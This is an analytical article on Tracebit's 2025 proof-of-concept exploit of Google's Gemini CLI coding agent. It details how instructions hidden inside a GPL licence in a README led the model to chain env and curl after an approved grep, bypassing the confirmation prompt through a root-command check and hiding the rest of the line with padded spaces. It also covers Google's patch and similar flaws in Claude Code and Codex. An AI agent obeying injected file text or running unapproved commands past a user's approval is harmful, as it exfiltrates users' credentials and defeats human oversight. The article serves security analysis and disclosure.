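# Tracebit's 2025 prompt-injection exploit of Google's Gemini CLI

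## How Gemini CLI ran commands and asked for permission

In late June 2025, the security firm Tracebit found a way to make Gemini CLI, Google's new coding agent, run commands the user had not approved and send the user's passwords and access keys to an outside server. The malicious instructions were in a text file in the project the user had asked about. Tracebit reported the flaw to Google on 27 June, two days after the program's release. Google fixed it in version 0.1.14 on 25 July, and Sam Cox of Tracebit published the finding on 28 July. Cox's attack was a proof of concept and was not used against victims.

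Cox is Tracebit's co-founder and chief technology officer, according to ITPro's *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool*. Tracebit sells canaries, which are decoy credentials and cloud resources that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so any use of one points to an intruder. The company therefore benefits from stories about stolen credentials, and Cox's article ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. Outsiders can still check much of the account because Google publishes Gemini CLI's source code.

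### From a question to a command

Gemini CLI is a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. It works in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands (CLI stands for "command-line interface"). Google's launch post of 25 June, *Gemini CLI* (Mullen and Salva, 2025), offered it free to anyone with a personal Google account, with up to 1,000 model requests a day. The post also presented the open code as a safety feature, since developers could read it and "verify its security implications".

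The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had a few days of early access to the program. In *Gemini CLI*, Willison (2025) described it as the third "terminal agent", after Anthropic's Claude Code in February and OpenAI's Codex CLI in April. He counted eleven tools, which are operations the model can use through the program, such as reading a file, fetching a web page or executing a shell command.

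The model runs on Google's servers and has no direct access to the user's machine. It can only return text, which may include a request for the program to use a tool. Google's *Gemini CLI Architecture Overview* describes the sequence. If a user opens a project and types "Tell me about this project", the program sends Gemini the question, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. Gemini replies with a request to list the folder and read a file or two. Operations that only read may go ahead without the user's consent, so the program fetches the files and sends their contents back to the model.

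Next, the model might request a shell command such as `git log -n 3`, which prints the project's last three recorded changes. Before editing files or running a shell command, the program displays a confirmation prompt with the tool's name and arguments. If the user approves, the program runs the command and returns the output to Gemini, which either writes an answer or requests another tool.

Gemini CLI runs commands with a tool called `run_shell_command`. According to Google's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, the tool takes the exact command as a string, plus an optional description and an optional folder to run it in. On Mac and Linux, the program passes the string to bash, a common shell (a program that interprets typed commands). On Windows, it uses `cmd.exe`. The model then receives the command's output, any error messages, and an exit code. The model writes the command as free text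 rather than choosing from a list of safe operations, and bash runs the whole line with the user's own permissions unless a sandbox or some other restriction prevents it. The model also writes the description, which the program shows to the user, according to a later version of the same page.

The name grep in Willison's list can be confusing because Gemini CLI's built-in search tool shares it with a standard Unix search program. Tracebit's attack used the Unix program, which the model can run only through `run_shell_command` and therefore only by getting past the confirmation prompt.

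Google left it to the program to ask the user for permission to run commands. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types, Google told the model not to ask for permission because "the user will be presented with a confirmation dialogue upon use". Willison extracted these instructions from the source code and posted them on GitHub, as simonw, in *System prompt for Gemini CLI*. Google also instructed the model to explain any command that would modify files or the state of the system, and never to introduce code that exposes secrets. The rule about explaining doesn't cover the kind of command that matters in this case, one that copies the user's settings and sends them elsewhere, because such a command modifies nothing.

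### Files as instructions

Some of the text that reaches the model comes from the project itself. Developers can write guidance for the agent, such as a rule to indent code by two spaces, in a plain-language context file, named `GEMINI.md` by default. The program looks for these files in the user's home folder, in the project's folder and those above it, and in subfolders. It joins everything it finds and sends it with every prompt, as Google's *Provide Context with GEMINI.md Files* explains. This is convenient for a team working on its own code, but when someone uses the program on a project downloaded from a stranger, the stranger has written part of the prompt.

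A README introduces a project to human readers. Gemini CLI does not load it automatically under its default settings, but the model tends to open it anyway. The system prompt mentions README files only once, as a place to find the right commands for running a project's tests. Its general instructions also encourage opening them, because they tell the model to search the project extensively before explaining code and never to assume what a file contains. The README is the obvious place to learn what a project does, and Cox judged it "highly likely" that Gemini would load a file with that name. Tracebit's attack relied on this tendency and did not need a `GEMINI.md` file.

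Reading a stranger's file is risky because the model may follow instructions in it instead of only describing the contents. Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. It is "indirect" when the text arrives in a file or web page rather than from the user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model complies.

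David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published that explanation in December 2025, some months after the Gemini CLI case, but the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The title compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of database code into, for instance, a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as code. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. A model receives the system prompt, the user's question and the README as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. Developers can train a model to give some passages priority, or mark which passages are data. David C grants that such measures make attacks harder, but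 they do not create a boundary that the model is bound to respect, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness.

Google's instruction about secrets therefore could not reliably protect them, because an attacker's sentence in a README would be part of the same prompt and could override it. David C advises relying mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of what the model outputs, and assuming that a successful injection lets the attacker use the model's tools directly. Gemini CLI's tools included a shell, so on that assumption an attacker could run commands on the user's machine. The safeguard every user had by default was the confirmation prompt.

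### Once, or for the whole session

At the prompt, a user could refuse a command, approve it once, or let the agent run it without asking again until the program closed. The last option added the command to an allow-list, which Tracebit calls the whitelist. Gemini CLI kept this list only in memory, so each new session began with an empty one.

The list stored only the program's name, not the full command the user had seen. A screen capture in *Gemini CLI Crash*, a write-up of a bug in a later version, shows the difference. The command to be run is `python3 --version`, which only prints a version number, but the question on the screen is "Allow execution of: 'python3'?", and the answers include "Yes, allow once" and "Yes, allow always ...". Because `python3` can run any Python code, a user who chooses to always allow it after seeing this harmless command has approved far more than that command.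 The risk looks much smaller with `grep`, which searches text and prints the lines that match.

Cox thought that many users would pick the lasting approval for `grep`, partly because the search looks safe and partly because people who know the program expect to need several attempts to find what they want. Cox did not test this on users, but it is plausible, and later figures from another product offer some support. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% alone is weak evidence, because most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval. The 62% combines two behaviours, so it does not show how many people chose the lasting approval.

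The same article reports a more telling experiment. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk. Even so, the fall within a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people who see one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

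An allow-list reduces the number of prompts, which could in principle make the remaining ones more effective, because a user who sees fewer may read each more carefully. This benefit depends on the program matching new commands against the list correctly. At launch, the session allow-list was the usual way to stop the prompts. Later versions added finer controls, and users and administrators can now write rules in a file to allow, deny or require confirmation for particular commands, as Google's *Policy engine* describes.

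### Several commands on one line

Matching is harder because shells accept several commands on one line, joined by separators, which is called command chaining. After a semicolon, the shell runs the next command whether or not the previous one succeeded. After `&&`, it runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded, and after `||`, only if it failed.

Programmers chain commands all the time, and Google encouraged the model to do it too. The system prompt that simonw posted includes the advice to combine shell commands "whenever possible to save time/steps", with this example:

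```
git status && git diff HEAD && git log -n 3
```

The line reports which files have changed, then shows the changes, then lists the last three entries in the project's history. All three parts call the same program, `git`, so a user who has allowed `git` for the session would hardly object. Another example in the system prompt is less simple:

```
ruff check src/auth.py && pytest
```

Here `ruff` inspects a file for mistakes without executing any of the project's code, while `pytest` executes that code to run the project's tests. If a user has allowed only `ruff` for the session, Gemini CLI should stop and ask about `pytest`, which requires splitting the line where bash would split it and looking up each part. A check that looked only at the first word would find `ruff` on the list and let the whole line through. Chained lines were a normal part of the agent's work from its first day,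 so any code that compared commands with the allow-list had to handle them.

### What a command could reach

A command that Gemini CLI runs can read the user's environment variables, which are named settings that a program normally passes on to any program it starts. Many hold routine information, such as the user's preferred language. Developers also store passwords and access keys in them to keep these secrets out of the code. The command `env` prints all the variables.

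Gemini CLI's own setup could put a secret in an environment variable. An early README for the project, *Gemini Code*, tells users to store a Gemini access key in `GEMINI_API_KEY` and gives a command for adding it to the shell's startup file so that every new terminal has it. People who signed in with a Google account under the free offer did not need this key, but a developer may well have had others, for cloud services or databases. Sending such data from a victim's machine to an attacker is called exfiltration, and it requires one more ordinary program, any of several that can send text over the internet.

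The standard defence against hostile commands is a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. It works even when the user has approved the wrong command. Google's 2025 guide *Sandboxing in the Gemini CLI* describes two kinds. On a Mac, the agent can use Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system. On Macs and other systems, it can run inside a container, a sealed-off environment that the user creates with Docker or Podman.

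The sandbox was off by default, and users had to switch it on with the option `-s` or through a setting. Tracebit ran its demonstration without it, with the words "no sandbox" shown in red at the bottom of the screen. Even with the sandbox on, the default Seatbelt profile stopped commands from writing files outside the project but allowed network access, so a command could still send data out. According to the current edition of Google's guide, *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the default profile still allows network access and broad reading of files. The 2025 guide also listed stricter profiles, including `permissive-closed`, which blocked network access, but users had to select one by name.

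## Tracebit's demonstration with a poisoned README

Cox built a small project that a developer might download and ask Gemini CLI to explain. It had two files. `main.py` was a harmless Python script with a few functions for manipulating bits. According to Tracebit's post, an attacker could instead use whatever content was most likely to make the target run the agent on the project. The README held the injected instructions.

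CyberScoop's *Researchers flag flaw in Google's AI coding assistant* describes a video showing the attack from the user's side. A researcher asks the agent to look at the codebase while a separate server, standing in for the attacker's, listens for incoming data. The researcher approves one request, and the user's credentials arrive at the server.

### A licence nobody reads to the end

Cox filled the README with the full text of the GNU General Public License, a standard licence for open-source software, and hid the instructions inside it. The licence runs to thousands of words, and its wording is the same in every project that uses it. An experienced developer recognises it from the opening line and has no reason to read on. A careful developer might wonder why the README contained a licence and no description of the project, but would still be unlikely to read all of it.

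Gemini may recognise the licence just as quickly, but it processes the whole file before replying, including any instructions in the middle. Cox could leave the instructions unencrypted and visible to anyone who scrolled far enough.

Cox surrounded the instructions with what the post calls an "envelope", a passage meant to make Gemini act on them without revealing them to the user. Without it, the model might have alerted the user by mentioning the README's odd requests in its answer.

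### A harmless search, then a longer line

The instructions first led Gemini to request a `grep` search of the README for setup instructions, a sensible step when someone asks about an unfamiliar project. Gemini CLI showed its usual confirmation prompt, and the attack depended on the user choosing to allow `grep` for the rest of the session. Google's later guide, *Execute shell commands*, describes "Allow always" as trusting "this specific command" until the session ends. In the version Cox attacked, the choice covered any line the program identified as a `grep` command.

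The search could have exposed the attack. The injected instructions in the README included the search command itself, so a plain search for "Setup" would have matched that passage too and printed it on the user's screen. Cox avoided this by having `grep` match the word only at the start of a line.

CyberScoop describes the approval differently, saying that the agent asked to execute an .md file. In Tracebit's post, the user approved `grep`, and the README was only the file to be searched.

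Once `grep` was on the allow-list, Gemini requested a second line. It began with another `grep` search, followed by a semicolon and two more programs. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* identifies these as `env`, which prints the environment variables, and `curl`, which transfers data over the internet. Gemini CLI identified the line as a `grep` command and, because `grep` was on the list, passed the whole line to the shell without asking the user, and the shell ran all of it.

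A comment in a later copy of the program's source code shows how one function reduces a line to its "root" command (Google, 2025). Given `git status && npm test`, the function returns `git`. If the program checks only the root, a user who has allowed `git` has also allowed `npm test`, which runs the project's tests.

The table below sets this example beside Cox's two requests, with placeholders in brackets.

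| What the permission check compared with the allow-list | What the shell ran |
|---|---|
| `git` | `git status`, then `npm test` |
| `grep` | `grep` [search for setup instructions] |
| `grep` | `grep` [another search], then [print the environment variables], then [send them to the attacker's server] |

The left-hand entry is the same for both of Cox's requests. The program prompted the user only at the first request, because `grep` was on the list by the second.

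The check went no further than `grep`, so any command could follow the semicolon. Cox writes that the added command "could be anything" and mentions deleting files or installing a remote shell, which would let the attacker type commands on the victim's machine. Tracebit demonstrated only the theft of environment variables, but Cox's wider claim is still sound.

### Hiding the rest of the line

Gemini CLI displayed every command it ran, including those the allow-list let through, so a user watching the screen would have seen the added commands and probably recognised them as malicious. That would have been too late to stop the theft, but the user could still have cancelled the stolen keys before the attacker did much with them.

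Cox got round this by putting a long run of spaces between the `grep` search and the harmful commands. Cox had found by experimenting that if a command contained such a run and also returned some output, the display left out everything after the spaces. The shell ignores extra spaces between the parts of a command, so they didn't change what ran. Cox also adjusted the search to print something without revealing the injected text, so the user saw what looked like another search.

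SC Media describes this flaw as hiding the results of a command, whereas Tracebit says it hid the text of the command itself. The difference matters to users because a command that quietly uploads data may have no results worth noticing, leaving its text as the only visible sign of what it does.

By this point the user had given the program two inputs, evidently the opening request and the answer to the `grep` prompt. The user had seen Gemini inspect the project and describe it, but Gemini had also sent the environment variables to the attacker's server.

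### Three faults

Tracebit attributes the attack to a combination of prompt injection, inadequate checking of commands and a misleading display. Removing any one of these would have changed the outcome in a different way.

If Gemini had treated the README purely as material to describe, it would not have requested the second line, and the attack would have failed before the other two flaws mattered. Those flaws would still have been in the program. Gemini also chained commands in ordinary work, so it could have put an unapproved command after an approved one without an attacker. Google also could not have counted on making Gemini treat READMEs purely as material to describe, for the reasons David C gives.

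Gemini CLI matched commands using ordinary code, which Google could correct. A check that split the line at the semicolon would have found programs the user had never approved and asked about them. Tracebit reports that the fixed version does ask. The theft would then have depended on the user's answer, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that this is far from complete protection. But an attentive programmer would at least have had a chance to object to a request to send data to an unknown server during a search for setup instructions.

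That objection depends on the user seeing the whole command. Cox reports that spaces hid part of commands Gemini CLI had already run, but does not say whether they would also have hidden part of a command in a confirmation prompt. If so, Gemini CLI could have checked the command correctly and still shown the user a prompt with the malicious part hidden. Cox says the malicious command is clearly visible in the fixed version.

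Correcting only the display would have done the least to prevent the theft. The matching flaw would still have let the command run without the user's approval, and the data would have left the machine before the user could read the line. But the display flaw made it likely that the user would never find out, so correcting it would have given them a chance to notice, replace the stolen keys and warn others about the project.

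### What the attack needed

The attack worked on Gemini CLI as installed. The user did not have to mark the project as trusted or start the program with an option such as `--yolo`, which turns off the confirmation prompts. The attacker needed no access to the victim's computer beyond getting the two files onto it.

Several other things had to go right:

- The user had to run a version earlier than 0.1.14 on the attacker's project.
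- Gemini had to open the README and follow the instructions in it, twice and in the right order.
- The user had to allow `grep` for the session. Someone who approved only the single search would have got another prompt at the second line.
- The environment variables had to contain something worth stealing, and the command had to be able to reach the internet.

A sandbox could have helped with the last condition. iTnews' *Google's Gemini CLI agent could run malicious code silently* states that enabling one would have prevented the attack. That claim is too broad, because the default sandbox profile on a Mac allowed network access.

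TechRadar's *Google Gemini security flaw could have let anyone access systems* called the attack "not that easy to pull off", since it required some setup and a trusted command on the allow-list. Cox stressed that developers often use agents like Gemini CLI to look through code they have no reason to trust, such as an open-source library or a job candidate's submission. The two views are compatible because preparing the files took little work, but the attacker could not control what the model and the user did next.

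How often the attack would have worked is unknown. Tracebit's post gives no success rate or number of trials, and it doesn't say how many wordings Cox tried before settling on one. The post's summary says that inspecting untrusted code "consistently" leads to silent execution of malicious commands, but a later passage says only that a user is "likely - though of course not certain" to notice nothing. Cox also found it "quite possible" to carry out the two stages reliably.

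These figures would matter because a language model can respond differently to the same text from one run to the next. The choice at the `grep` prompt is a separate source of doubt, because a researcher made it in the video, presumably knowing what the attack required. A developer new to the project might have chosen differently. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack was possible under default settings, but it doesn't show what share of real users would have fallen for it.

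Another programmer's experience suggests that the wording of the injection mattered. David Wong, a co-founder of the security firm zkSecurity, tried a similar attack by placing instructions for the agent in a project. In *Weaponizing AI Assistants*, Wong recounts that the first version did not work on Gemini. Wong then asked Gemini for help, got a better text and edited it further before considering it finished.

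So Gemini did not follow every instruction it found in a file. The failure was only a small setback for Wong, though. An attacker can rewrite the text in private until it works and publish only the successful version. Even a modest success rate might then be enough, because one README in a popular project would reach many developers without further work by the attacker.

### No known victims

There is no known report of anyone using this attack against a real victim. Snyk, a security company that keeps a database of flaws in software packages, lists the exploit's maturity as "Proof of Concept" in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (2025). It published that entry on 31 July, three days after Cox's post, so the rating is weak evidence about what happened later.

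Some news reports could give the impression that attackers had exploited the flaw. TechRadar wrote that it "allowed threat actors to target software developers with malware", and Techzine's *Vulnerability discovered in Google Gemini CLI, patch required* wrote that "attackers were able to" hide commands and send environment variables to their own servers. Both articles are based on Tracebit's research, and neither identifies an attack by anyone else. SC Media was more careful and called the target "hypothetical".

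The record is also easy to misread because Gemini CLI did real damage that month in an unrelated case. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported on 21 July 2025 that the agent had permanently destroyed his files. It had tried and failed to create a folder, then moved files as if the folder existed, overwriting all but one of them. No attacker was involved. A 2026 copy of the database lists no other incident under Gemini CLI.

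The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, runs a similar monitor. Its AI-generated entry, *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), combines the two cases under the label "AI Incident", citing "direct realized harm". That phrase refers to the deletion of files, but the summary also mentions "silent data exfiltration", so someone who read only the label and summary could easily conclude that someone's data had been stolen.

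The lack of reported victims is only partly reassuring, because a victim would have had trouble discovering the theft. Cox found that the records Gemini CLI kept on the user's machine seemed to contain only what the user had typed, not the model's replies or the commands it had run. For more certainty, Cox suggested searching for injected instructions in the projects on which the agent had run. The records could help a little, since the program created a folder for each location where someone had used it. But it named each folder with a hash, a code computed from the location, so a user could check a suspected project against the records but could not get a list of projects from them.

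An attacker who used a public project would have left the instructions visible to others until someone deleted them, so widespread use of the attack would probably have been discovered. But an attack through a project sent privately to a single developer, for example as part of a job application, could have gone unnoticed.

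## The code, Google's handling of the report and the patch

Snyk attributes the flaw to two functions in Gemini CLI, `getCommandRoot()` and `isCommandAllowed()`. Only `getCommandRoot()` affected whether a user with default settings saw a confirmation prompt.

### Two checks on the same command

`getCommandRoot()` identified the program that a command line called. In early source code for the shell tool, it deleted brackets and braces, split the line at every space, semicolon, ampersand and vertical bar, and kept the first piece. If that piece was a path such as `/usr/bin/grep`, it kept only the last part, `grep`. The session allow-list held names produced this way.

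The function cut Cox's line at the semicolon but threw away everything after the first word. It also discarded the program's path, which was risky, although Cox's attack didn't use this. A user who had allowed `grep` had also allowed any other program called `grep`, including one that an attacker had put in the project folder.

Google's programmers added `isCommandAllowed()` in a separate commit, number 2605, *feat: allow command-specific restrictions for ShellTool*. The function enforced two lists that a user or administrator could write into a settings file. `coreTools` could restrict the agent to specific shell commands, and `excludeTools` could block specific commands. If a command failed this check, the program refused it without asking the user. By default, neither list had such entries, so the function let every command through to the next stage.

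At first, `isCommandAllowed()` compared the whole line with each entry in the lists of allowed and banned commands. If the settings allowed only `ls -l`, which lists files, the program refused a line that added another command after it. But bans were easy to get round, because a ban on `rm -rf /`, an attempt to delete everything on the machine, did not match a longer line that contained it. Google warned in its documentation that these bans were "not a security mechanism" and recommended listing the permitted commands instead.

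Commit #2653, *feat(shell): Enable prefix matching for flexible command validation*, let an entry for `git` in the lists also cover `git status` and `git log`. Comparing only the start of a line would have let chained commands through, so the new code split the line at `&&`, `||`, `|` and `;` and checked every part. It also refused any line with command substitution, which places one command inside another.

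The commit includes a test in which the settings allow only `gh issue list`, which lists a project's reported problems, and the check is expected to refuse `gh issue list; rm -rf /`. `getCommandRoot()` would have reduced the same line to `gh`, so a user who had allowed `gh` for the session would have seen no prompt. The new check did not treat a single `&` as a separator, although it also separates commands, but it would have caught a semicolon like the one in Cox's line.

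The session allow-list relied on a separate, weaker check. Commit #2653 did not change `getCommandRoot()`, even though the two functions were in the same file.

It is less clear whether Google already had the better code when Tracebit reported the flaw, because the date of #2653 is unsettled. GitHub numbers proposed changes in the order people open them, so this one was opened well before the July patch. It is also missing from the changes listed in *npm @google/gemini-cli 0.1.16*, which start before the release of version 0.1.13. Google had probably adopted it before that list begins, but this could have been before or after 27 June. If Google adopted it before that date, its programmers had seen the danger of chained commands in one part of the program and missed it in another. Otherwise, they had an example of the repair in the same file while Tracebit's report was pending.

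Snyk also blames `isCommandAllowed()` but does not explain why. Under default settings, that function had no lists to enforce, so it would have allowed Cox's line no matter how carefully it split the line into commands. The decisive mistake was using `getCommandRoot()` on a whole line as if it held one command.

### Twenty-six days before the regrade

Tracebit sent its report to Google's Vulnerability Disclosure Program. Google graded the report the same day and changed the grade almost four weeks later.

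| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Tracebit reports the flaw, and Google grades it P2/S4 | 0 |
| 23 July | Google regrades it P1/S1 and escalates it to the product team | 26 |
| 25 July | Google releases the fix in version 0.1.14 | 28 |
| 28 July | Tracebit publishes on the date agreed with Google | 31 |

P stands for priority and S for severity, and lower numbers are more serious. Google's guide to its issue tracker describes P2 as the default priority, for problems that need attention "on a reasonable timescale". P1 is for problems that need attention quickly, such as one that significantly affects a large percentage of users. The guide also says that teams generally have their own criteria, so these descriptions only approximate what the grades mean in this case.

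It does not define the severity levels, but the guidelines for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, give some idea of the scale. They use S0, or critical, for attacks that can read or write anything on the computer with the user's full privileges. Cox's attack could do roughly that once the user had allowed `grep`, so S4, at the mild end of the scale, looks much too low. But a browser is supposed to keep websites away from the rest of the computer, while Gemini CLI exists to run commands on it, so the team that assessed Tracebit's report may have used different standards.

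Neither company has explained the change. P2 is the default, so the original P2 may not reflect any judgement. S4 could have reflected a considered view that the flaw was minor, or it could have been a provisional grade given before anyone examined the report closely.

Google may have changed the grade because the flaw had become public. Tracebit says several other people found at least the flaw in command checking before Google fixed it. Wong described it publicly on 20 July, three days before the regrade. The timing suggests a link, but there is no evidence that anyone at Google acted because of Wong's post. Publicity makes a repair more urgent without changing what an attacker can do, so it would explain a rise in priority better than a rise in severity. Because severity rose by three levels and priority by only one, it seems more likely that someone at Google had reconsidered the possible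 damage.

Google released the fix two days after the regrade. That suggests the repair was fairly simple and the low grade caused much of the delay, unless Google's programmers had started work before 23 July. The total of 28 days was not unusually long for a serious flaw. Chromium aims to get patches for critical flaws to all Chrome users in under 30 days, but that is a stricter target because it includes delivery to users. The release of version 0.1.14 only made the fix available to install.

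### What version 0.1.14 changed

When Cox tried the same injection on the fixed version, the malicious command was visible. A user who had allowed only `grep` would also have had to approve `env` and `curl` before it could run.

Later versions of the source code still contain `getCommandRoot()`, but they also have a function that splits a chained line into separate commands. `getCommandRoot()` returns a sensible result when used on one command at a time. It is not certain which code change in 0.1.14 fixed the vulnerability. The changelog published with 0.1.16 covers the period, but it does not mention Tracebit or identify any change as the response to its report.

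The patch fixed the matching and the display but did not stop Gemini from following instructions in a README. Cox's test of the new version is evidence of this, because the program could prompt the user about the extra commands only if Gemini had followed the injected instructions and requested them. Another tester, veganmosfet (2025), found in *Playing with Gemini CLI* that version 0.1.14 had fixed the main flaw "but not completely" and that the model still followed injected text.

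Correct matching also does little to protect a user who has already allowed `curl` for the session, as a developer who often downloads files might. An allow-list that stores only program names cannot distinguish a `curl` command that downloads a file from one that uploads the user's keys.

### The sandbox and its default

Google saw an early draft of Cox's post and sent a comment on 25 July, the day it released the fix. Tracebit printed the comment in full. Google's disclosure team wrote that the program's security model was "centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing". The team cited the support for Docker, Podman and Seatbelt, and the ready-made containers that Gemini CLI could use automatically. It also said that users who chose to work without a sandbox saw a warning in red text throughout the session.

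Cox acknowledged the warning but replied that "no sandbox" was the default for anyone who installed and ran the program.

Google's comment shows that a sandbox was available as further protection and that the program did not hide when it was off. The sandbox may not have stopped this theft, however, because the default Mac profile allowed network access. A container would probably have exposed fewer secrets, since programs inside one receive the computer's environment variables only if something passes them in.

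The warning is a limited defence because it told users that commands would run without a sandbox, but not that commands could run without their approval. A user who noticed the red text could reasonably have relied on the confirmation prompts instead, but those failed. The comment also describes these users as having chosen not to use sandboxing, although most may never have made that choice.

Google's documentation makes it harder to argue that security rested on the sandbox alone. In the text that came with commit #2653, Google described how it checked commands against the configured lists as "designed to be secure and flexible". That sentence did not refer to the session allow-list, but it shows that Google treated command checks as a form of protection. Google also raised the grade of Tracebit's finding to P1/S1 and changed the code, treating the finding as a flaw to be fixed whether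 or not the user had enabled the sandbox.

Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default, as Cox points out, so the attack needed no unusual or careless configuration. The default does not show how many people worked without a sandbox, or that Google should have turned one on for everybody. A sandbox can get in the way of ordinary work, such as when a developer's tools need files outside the project, and the container option requires Docker or Podman. Tracebit itself recommends using a sandbox wherever possible, so the two companies agree that it helps. They disagree about how much Google could expect from a protection that users had to find and turn on.

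Google is more clearly responsible for the faulty check, because it wrote the code that determined when to ask for approval. Users had no practical way of knowing that approving `grep` also approved whatever came after it.

### How databases recorded the flaw

Snyk credits Cox, rates the flaw as high severity and lists every version before 0.1.14 as affected. It gives 27 July as the date of disclosure, a day earlier than Tracebit does.

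Snyk files the flaw under CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The attack began with prompt injection, but Google repaired the ordinary code for matching and displaying commands. Someone who saw only the label might wrongly conclude that Google had found a way to make Gemini ignore malicious instructions.

The entry also states that no CVE number is available. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public numbering system that lets companies and security tools refer to the same flaw. A team that checks its software only against CVE lists could therefore miss old versions of Gemini CLI that a check against Snyk's database would find. A later Gemini CLI flaw does have a number, and Rapid7, another security company, lists it as CVE-2026-12537.

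The OECD entry that merges Tracebit's finding with Gupta's lost files says the reports led Google to issue "urgent patches to address these AI-induced harms", which implies that Google fixed both problems. Version 0.1.14 made the program ask about chained commands and show them properly, but there is no evidence that it stopped the agent from moving files into a folder that did not exist. Calling the patches "urgent" is also misleading, because 26 days passed before Google regraded Tracebit's report.

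### Upgrading and checking for past attacks

Tracebit advises users to install version 0.1.14 or later. Many probably had to do this manually, because the 0.1.16 change list shows automatic updates being added only shortly before the entry for version 0.1.15. Keys that an attacker has already copied remain usable after an upgrade until the owner replaces them or they expire.

Finding out whether that has happened is difficult. The local records, in `~/.gemini/tmp`, seemed to hold only the user's own words, so a question such as "Tell me about this repo" would look the same whether or not an attack had followed. Searching project files, as Cox suggested, could reveal an attempt, but it would not prove that Gemini had obeyed the instructions, and it would find nothing if the user had since deleted the project.

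Cox noted that Gemini CLI seemed to have gained support for recording its exchanges with the model, which could make later investigations easier. The list of changes for 0.1.16 includes one that logs "the entire request and response object", between the entries for 0.1.13 and 0.1.15. Such a log could contain the injected text and the command that Gemini requested, but it would not cover the weeks before the feature existed, which include most of the time when the original attack worked. A developer who had used an early version on a stranger's code, and had allowed a command for the session, would therefore have been safer replacing any exposed keys than relying on the logs to rule out a theft.

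## Independent reports, other coding agents and later tests

Wong described the command-matching flaw on 20 July 2025, five days before the patch and eight days before Cox's post. Wong had installed Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI to build toy programs, and noticed in ordinary use that commands had begun to run without the usual approval prompt. In Gemini CLI, allowing `cat`, which prints a file's contents, also allowed any command line that began with `cat`.

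Wong then set up a malicious project to exploit this. Wong put the instructions in a context file, which Gemini CLI loads automatically, so the attack did not depend on the model opening a README. The plan was otherwise close to Cox's. Gemini would request a harmless `git` command, which the user might allow for the session, and then a longer command that also began with `git` but then downloaded and ran a script. The instructions told Gemini to do this before reading any other file, even if the user had only asked for an explanation of the project.

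Tracebit had published nothing at that point, so Wong's report is good independent evidence that the check stopped at the first program and that a file in a project could exploit it. Wong gives less detail than Cox, with no version number or count of attempts, and says only that the final test "seems to work". The script in that test was harmless and asked whichever coding agent it found to write down the computer's IP address. Wong didn't try to hide the second half of the line, so the report doesn't support Cox's claim that a run of spaces could keep a command off the screen.

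Tracebit links to three independent discoveries of the faulty command check, all from before the patch. If several people found the flaw within weeks of the program's release, it can't have been very hard to find, and a criminal could have found it too. These discoveries support the rest of Cox's attack less strongly.

### Tracebit's comparison with Codex and Claude

Cox also investigated OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude and concluded that they "do not appear to be vulnerable", because both products analysed commands more carefully and their models seemed harder to manipulate with injected text. Elsewhere in Tracebit's post, Cox makes the stronger claim that layers of protection in other tools made the attack "impossible".

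The tests give limited support for that conclusion, because no versions, dates or number of attempts are stated. It is also unclear whether Cox rewrote the injection for each model. Wong's first text failed on Gemini and a revised one did better, so a text that Cox had refined against Gemini might fail on Claude but work after further revision. The claim about command checking is easier to assess, because public records show flaws in both products' approval systems at around the same time.

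An error in how Claude Code analysed commands let an untrusted command run without the confirmation prompt. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), the error affected versions before 1.0.20, and an attacker needed a way to get text into the model's context, as Cox did with the README. Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate found the flaw during Claude Code's research preview, according to his *InversePrompt*. GitLab's entry is from 4 August, a week after Cox's post, but the flaw had been fixed by mid-July, when a copy of ClaudeLog's *Claude Code Release Notes* already listed version 1.0.27. Claude Code normally updates itself, so Cox probably tested a repaired version, unless the tests came very soon after Tracebit's report to Google.

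Codex CLI had a different kind of flaw. It automatically approved ripgrep, a search program similar to `grep`, even with options that could make it do more than search. Splitting the line into separate commands would not have prevented this, because there was only one command. NVD's *CVE-2025-54558 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions before 0.9.0 as affected and dates from 24 July. OpenAI had therefore published the fix at least four days before Cox's post, but Cox may have tested Codex before or after the fix.

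Neither record shows that Cox's attack would have worked on Codex or Claude Code. Gemini CLI's error was cruder than theirs, since anyone could exploit it with a semicolon. But Tracebit's praise for "robust parsing" looks generous given these records, because Anthropic had only recently repaired a serious mistake in its command checking, and OpenAI may not yet have repaired its own when Cox ran the tests.

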